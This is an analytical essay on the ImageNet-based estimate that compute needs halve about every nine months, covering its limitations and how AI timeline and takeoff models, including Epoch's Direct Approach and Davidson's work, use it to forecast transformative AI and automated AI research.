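Erdil and Besiroglu could have trained such models themselves, but they noted that techniques for large models often do worse than older methods when scaled down, and that researchers have had little reason to fix this. The experiment might therefore make compute look like more of a bottleneck than it would be if researchers had tried hard to use less of it.

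Compute may also affect which algorithms researchers discover. In an online discussion of the paper, one reader argued that a halt to ever-larger training runs would at most roughly double the time to advanced AI. The reader reasoned that algorithms had contributed about as much as compute, and that researchers find better algorithms through many small experiments, which would continue. Another reader objected that the estimate can be used to make forecasts but not to draw conclusions about causes, because better algorithms come from trial and error, which uses compute. This reader argued that if computers had stayed as they were in 2011, the field would have missed most of its later discoveries rather than made them at half the speed.

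The first reader answered that a halt to large runs is much narrower than a freeze on all computing, since chips would keep getting cheaper and small experiments would go on. That is a fair reply, but it assumes that small experiments are enough. The Chinchilla correction partly supports both sides. Researchers found it by extrapolating from runs smaller than the ones they wanted to plan. Yet the mistake went uncorrected until 2022, probably because, as *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests, the experiments needed to reveal it were expensive and it did little harm until models became very large.

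DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, is similarly ambiguous evidence. Its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours on restricted chips, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 31 million on more powerful ones. DeepSeek's ingenuity seems to have made up for scarce compute, but its most important innovations work best at scale, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*.

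Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate cannot show how much accuracy would have improved with less compute. The year in their formula stands in for everything that improved algorithms over the decade, including whatever researchers learned from larger experiments. They attribute about 45% of the gain in accuracy to algorithms and 45% to compute, but if compute helped to produce the algorithms, having less of it would have reduced the gain by more than its 45% share suggests. For language models, Forethought concludes that if most gains depend on scale, a legal cap on the size of training runs would hold back capabilities for longer than the usual efficiency trends imply.

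### ImageNet as the yardstick

Even a perfect estimate of efficiency on ImageNet would not show how much better computers had become at recognising images. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026), a test score can show how a model would do on new images drawn in the same way as the test set, if the test images are numerous enough and independent of the model. Claims about other sets of images, or about image classification in general, need further evidence. Repeated use of one test set makes the score weaker evidence even about new images drawn in the same way, because researchers gradually adapt their models to the test set.

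This kind of adaptation counts as algorithmic progress in the formula. If a team finds a trick that raises accuracy only on ImageNet, the compute needed for a given score falls as it would after a real advance. Erdil and Besiroglu accepted that this had probably happened. They pointed to experiments in which networks trained to resist deliberately misleading images scored lower than ordinary networks on ImageNet but did better when researchers adapted them to more varied tasks. Researchers who select for ImageNet accuracy would pass over such networks.

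Erdil and Besiroglu called ImageNet a bad benchmark for computer vision. They used it because better benchmarks were too recent to have results for the older models they needed for a long record. The choice was reasonable, but it means the nine-month figure measures progress on the task researchers had spent the decade optimising for. Progress on tasks with slower or less direct feedback may well have been slower.

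Wrong labels can make gains at high accuracy look smaller than they were. If 1% to 2% of the labels are wrong, a model that recognised every image correctly would still lose one or two percentage points. A larger share of images could reasonably carry more than one label. Models choose the official label for these images more often than they would by chance, which suggests that they have partly learned the labellers' habits.

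The formula also counts training images without regard to their quality. If a newer collection has the same number of images but cleaner labels or more relevant pictures, models trained on it will do better, and the fit will attribute the difference to algorithms. This effect may be large in language models. Anson Ho argues in Epoch AI's newsletter that most of their measured gain comes from better data, including text written by other models. One example is DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from a larger one called BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with only 3% of the compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT.

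In 2026 a small open project called nanochat matched GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, at about one six-hundredth of the cost. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a rough guess at the sources of this saving: a factor of 8 from better data, a factor of 5 from better learning algorithms, and the rest from cheaper hardware and more efficient use of it.

Differences in training data are less of a problem for estimates in vision than in language. Many of the vision models trained only on the standard ImageNet images, so better data cannot explain the differences among them. Comparisons involving models first trained on larger datasets are more doubtful, because some of those datasets were designed to resemble ImageNet.

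## How timeline and takeoff models use the number

Forecasters have used the nine-month figure in both timeline and takeoff models. Timeline models estimate when AI will reach some level of ability by multiplying the training compute that developers will be able to afford by the efficiency that algorithms will have gained. An error in the rate of algorithmic progress compounds every year in these models. Takeoff models estimate how fast AI would improve once AI systems do most of the research. They divide the rate of algorithmic progress by the growth in research effort to find how much progress a given amount of research produces, so an error in the rate can change whether the projected progress speeds up or slows down.

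### Multiplying future compute

The Direct Approach, an interactive forecast that Epoch AI published in 2023, is a timeline model built on the vision estimate. It forecasts transformative AI, meaning AI that would bring about a change comparable to the industrial revolution if people deployed it widely. Such AI becomes achievable in the model once

efficiency gain × spending on the largest training run × operations per dollar > training compute required.

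The compute requirement comes from a scaling law for language models. As training compute grows, a judge has to read more of a model's writing to tell it apart from a human expert's. Epoch's staff guessed that AI would be transformative once a judge needed between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), a range they anchored to the length of a scientific paper. They then used the scaling law to estimate the compute needed to reach that point with 2023 algorithms, and counted later improvements in algorithms as extra compute.

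Epoch starts from Erdil and Besiroglu's rate of algorithmic progress, 0.4 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, with an 80% interval of 0.244 to 0.775. The central value is about a 2.5-fold gain a year, or a halving time of nine months. Epoch multiplies this rate by a factor for how well progress in vision carries over to models that might be transformative. The factor came from a staff poll and has a median of about 0.66, so the staff expected slower progress in those models than in vision. The adjusted central rate is 0.27 OOM a year, a halving about every 14 months. Epoch also caps the total gain at a level taken from a poll, with a median of about 160,000-fold.

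The gains below hold the transfer factor at its median and ignore the cap.

| Base rate (OOM a year) | Gain from 2022 to 2030 | Gain from 2022 to 2040 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.244 (bottom of the interval) | 20 | 820 |
| 0.4 (central estimate) | 130 | 60,000 |
| 0.55 (the model's appendix) | 830 | 3.7 million |
| 0.775 (top of the interval) | 13,000 | 1.8 billion |

At its median value, the cap has little effect by 2030. By 2040 it would constrain both faster cases, and the forecast would depend more on the staff's guess about the cap than on any measurement from computer vision.

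Epoch's documentation is inconsistent about the base rate of algorithmic progress. The main text cites the vision estimate, but the appendix that specifies the simulation uses a normal distribution with a mean of 0.55 and an 80% range of 0.35 to 0.75. That range matches the one from a staff poll, which the vision estimate replaced in July 2023, according to the update log. The appendix also lists a superseded range for growth in spending, so it is probably out of date. Anyone who rebuilt the model from the appendix would get about six times as much algorithmic progress by 2030 as the main text implies.

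With its default settings, the Direct Approach gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and 85% by 2050, with a median year of 2029. Epoch presented these 2023 forecasts as an illustration of what extrapolation implies and said they were not its authors' overall view. In the early years, growth in spending affects the forecasts more than the vision estimate does. The estimate of 0.27 orders of magnitude a year means growth of about 85% a year, while the main text assumes that spending on the largest training run grows by 146% to 246% a year until it nears a ceiling set by the size of the world economy.

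Erdil and Besiroglu advised against using point estimates near one doubling a year for timelines. That rate is well inside their interval of 4 to 25 months per doubling, and over eight years it gives a 256-fold gain. But the ends of the interval give gains of about 17 million-fold and 14-fold over the same period, so a forecast that uses only the middle value leaves out most of the uncertainty. The Direct Approach avoids this by drawing the rate from a distribution, although its central rate after the transfer adjustment is close to one doubling a year.

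The Direct Approach also assumes that algorithms improve at the same rate regardless of compute growth. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) drops that assumption. It forecasts the length of software task that AI agents can complete half the time, and it models algorithmic progress as driven by the compute available for experiments. If compute growth slows, training runs grow less and algorithms improve more slowly. This link between compute and algorithms is contestable, and it rules out a scenario that interests many takeoff modellers, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own software on a fixed stock of chips.

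### Dividing by research effort

If AI systems do AI research, better algorithms in effect add researchers, who find the next improvement sooner. But improvements also become harder to find as the easy ones run out. Takeoff models often weigh these two effects with a formula that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

growth rate of A = θ × I^λ / A^β

Here A is the efficiency of algorithms and I is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much it helps to have more people working at once, β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, and θ is a constant. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once.

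When effort and efficiency both grow exponentially, the growth rate of A is constant, so I^λ and A^β must grow equally fast. This gives

r = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort,

which is how a measured rate of algorithmic progress becomes an estimate of r.

If AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips, each doubling of efficiency allows twice as many of them to run, so I is proportional to A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − β). This growth rate rises over time if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r is greater than 1.

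Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate the threshold with AI researchers that each write one paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency takes one researcher two months and two papers, and each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of researchers. If every further doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the next two take 3 and 4.5 months. If each needs only 1.5 times as many papers, the next two take 1.5 and about 1.1 months.

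Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, calculated r for computer vision. They used the nine-month figure for efficiency growth and measured research effort by counting everyone who had written a paper that a publication database tagged as both computer vision and deep learning. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort gives an r of 1.45, which implies that the number of authors doubled about every 13 months. A Bayesian version, which allows for randomness in how research turns into progress, gives a median of 1.44 and a 90% interval of 0.82 to 2.42, with more than three quarters of the probability above 1.

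If research were automated, each doubling would take about 19% less time than the one before, using the median estimate. Each would take 16% longer at the bottom of the interval and a third less time at the top.

The calculation treats the halving time as exactly nine months, so its interval is narrower than the evidence justifies. Varying only the halving time, while keeping growth in the number of authors fixed, gives a wider range.

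| Halving time (months) | r |
| --- | --- |
| 4 (bottom of the 95% interval) | 3.3 |
| 9 | 1.45 |
| 13 | 1.0 |
| 16 (Hernandez and Brown) | 0.8 |
| 25 (top of the 95% interval) | 0.5 |

The threshold of 1 corresponds to a halving time of 13 months, well within Erdil and Besiroglu's interval. If Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months is right, the same author counts imply that progress would slow down.

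The close match between the median and the simple ratio is also weak support for either. The Bayesian calculation had only one observation, the total gain over the decade, and its starting assumptions made steady exponential growth typical, which favours values near the simple ratio. Erdil and colleagues had better data for the chess program Stockfish, with 255 measurements of efficiency and a daily count of the tests its developers ran. There the two methods gave different results, 2.4 for the simple ratio and about 0.8 for the full model.

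Author counts may not measure the right kind of effort. The count usually grows faster when a young field is defined narrowly, because it starts from a smaller base, and faster growth lowers r. Author counts also omit the growing compute used for experiments. If that compute helped improve the algorithms, r is too high for a scenario in which hardware stays fixed. Erdil and colleagues acknowledged that their results were sensitive to the choice of input and that they had too little data to test that choice.

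### From r to a takeoff forecast

The best-known early takeoff model assumed much slower algorithmic progress than a doubling every nine months. Tom Davidson's compute-centric model, which Open Philanthropy published in 2023, estimates the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. Davidson guessed that getting from the first to the second would take about 10,000 times as much effective compute. The model simulates how quickly better software, better chips and more spending would provide that increase as AI took over more of the research. Its median estimate was about three years.

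Davidson noted that most measurements of software progress in particular domains gave doubling times of one to two years, but the model uses 2.5 years because algorithms for training very general AI might improve more slowly. This followed Ajeya Cotra's forecast based on comparisons with the brain, which used doubling times of two to three years, according to Davidson's longer *Takeoff speeds report*. Combined with a rough estimate of growth in research spending, the 2.5-year figure gave 1.25 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of cumulative spending.

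Using nine months instead of 2.5 years, with the same growth in spending, would raise the figure from 1.25 to about 4.2. Davidson estimated that a more aggressive assumption about software would make AI that can do all cognitive tasks arrive two to five years earlier and make takeoff faster.

By 2025 the vision estimate had become a main source for r. Eth and Davidson cite the nine-month figure as one of several measurements of how fast software improves, but they give more weight to language models and settle on a doubling time of about six months. For r they rely more on vision, citing the median of 1.4 and the interval of 0.8 to 2.4, and they regard estimates from chess, logic solvers and other areas as less relevant to advanced AI. They argue that the true value is higher because the vision figure leaves out improvements made after training and gains in what AI systems can do, each of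 which might double r. Their best guess is a range of about 1 to 4.

The vision estimate concerns the compute needed to train a model, but the number of automated researchers that a set of chips can support depends on the compute needed to run each one. Eth and Davidson point out that both kinds of efficiency improved at nearly the same pace in OpenAI's image-recognition data, with training efficiency doubling every 16 months and runtime efficiency every 15. They treat an r above 1 for training as a rough indicator of accelerating progress but accept that it isn't proof.

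Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used the vision estimate to derive a single number for their simulation. They called the estimate the best-quality data on the question and adjusted it in five steps.

| Step | Resulting r |
| --- | --- |
| Vision estimate | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable (× 2) | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after training, such as fine-tuning (× 1.45) | 4 |
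| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| The scale of hardware stops growing (× 9/16) | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software approaches its limits (− 0.5) | 1.2 |

The factor of 9/16 is the ratio of Erdil and Besiroglu's halving time to Hernandez and Brown's. Davidson and Houlden reasoned that as researchers get more hardware, they can find easy improvements at each new scale, and that a fixed performance target mostly excludes these gains. But multiplying by 9/16 cancels the nine months. The vision estimate of r is about 13/9, and 13/9 × 9/16 is 13/16, or about 0.8, the same value that Hernandez and Brown's 16 months would have given. The final estimate of 1.2 therefore uses the older measurement of efficiency and the newer count of authors.

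Hardware scale also probably doesn't explain the gap between the two halving times, which may be noise. An adjustment of about this size may still be reasonable, because Forethought's calculation for language models implies a factor of 0.54, close to 9/16. In that calculation, the doubling time lengthens from 7 to 13 months when compute stays fixed.

Davidson and Houlden allowed r to range from 0.4 to 3.6, a factor of three either way. The interval around the halving time alone produces a range nearly that wide, so theirs leaves little room for uncertainty in the five adjustments. Their simulation gives about a 60% chance that automated research would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance for more than ten years. These results also depend on guesses about how much automation would speed up research at the start and how far software is from its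 limits. Davidson and Houlden described the whole exercise as a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

### Newer rates for language models

A rate measured in language models needs no adjustment for transfer from vision, and recent estimates are much faster than the vision estimate. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated a halving time of eight months, which was close to the vision figure. In 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year, a halving time of 4.6 months. Ho's own guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), is about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold.

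Part of the increase comes from a broader definition. Ho counts anything that reduces the training compute needed for a given capability, including better data, and considers "algorithmic progress" a misleading name for the total. Techniques applied after training add further gains. Eth and Davidson cite an informal estimate by the AI company Anthropic that better algorithms contribute a factor of 2.8 a year and post-training techniques another factor of 3. Multiplied together, these would give a factor of about 8.4 a year, close to Ho's guess.

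If a timeline model assumed algorithmic progress of sixfold or tenfold a year, its cap on total progress would largely determine the result. Over eight years, sixfold annual progress compounds to a 1.7-million-fold gain, and tenfold to a 100-million-fold gain. Both are far above the Direct Approach's median cap of 160,000.

In a takeoff model, a faster rate of algorithmic progress raises r if research effort has grown no faster than before. If the number of authors grew as fast as it did in vision, a tenfold yearly gain would give an r of about 3.6. The true figure is probably lower, because language model research has likely attracted people and money faster than vision research did.

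Some algorithmic gains appear only as training runs get larger. A lab whose compute has stopped growing cannot keep making those gains, so they should be left out of the numerator of r, which lowers r. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction of progress up to 2023, scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Removing all of that would cut an r of 3.6 to about 0.4, though this is an extreme case because part of that gain was available even at small scale. An r of 3.6 would fall below 1 if more than about 72% of the logarithmic gain depended on growing compute. For the vision estimate of 1.45, the threshold is about 31%.
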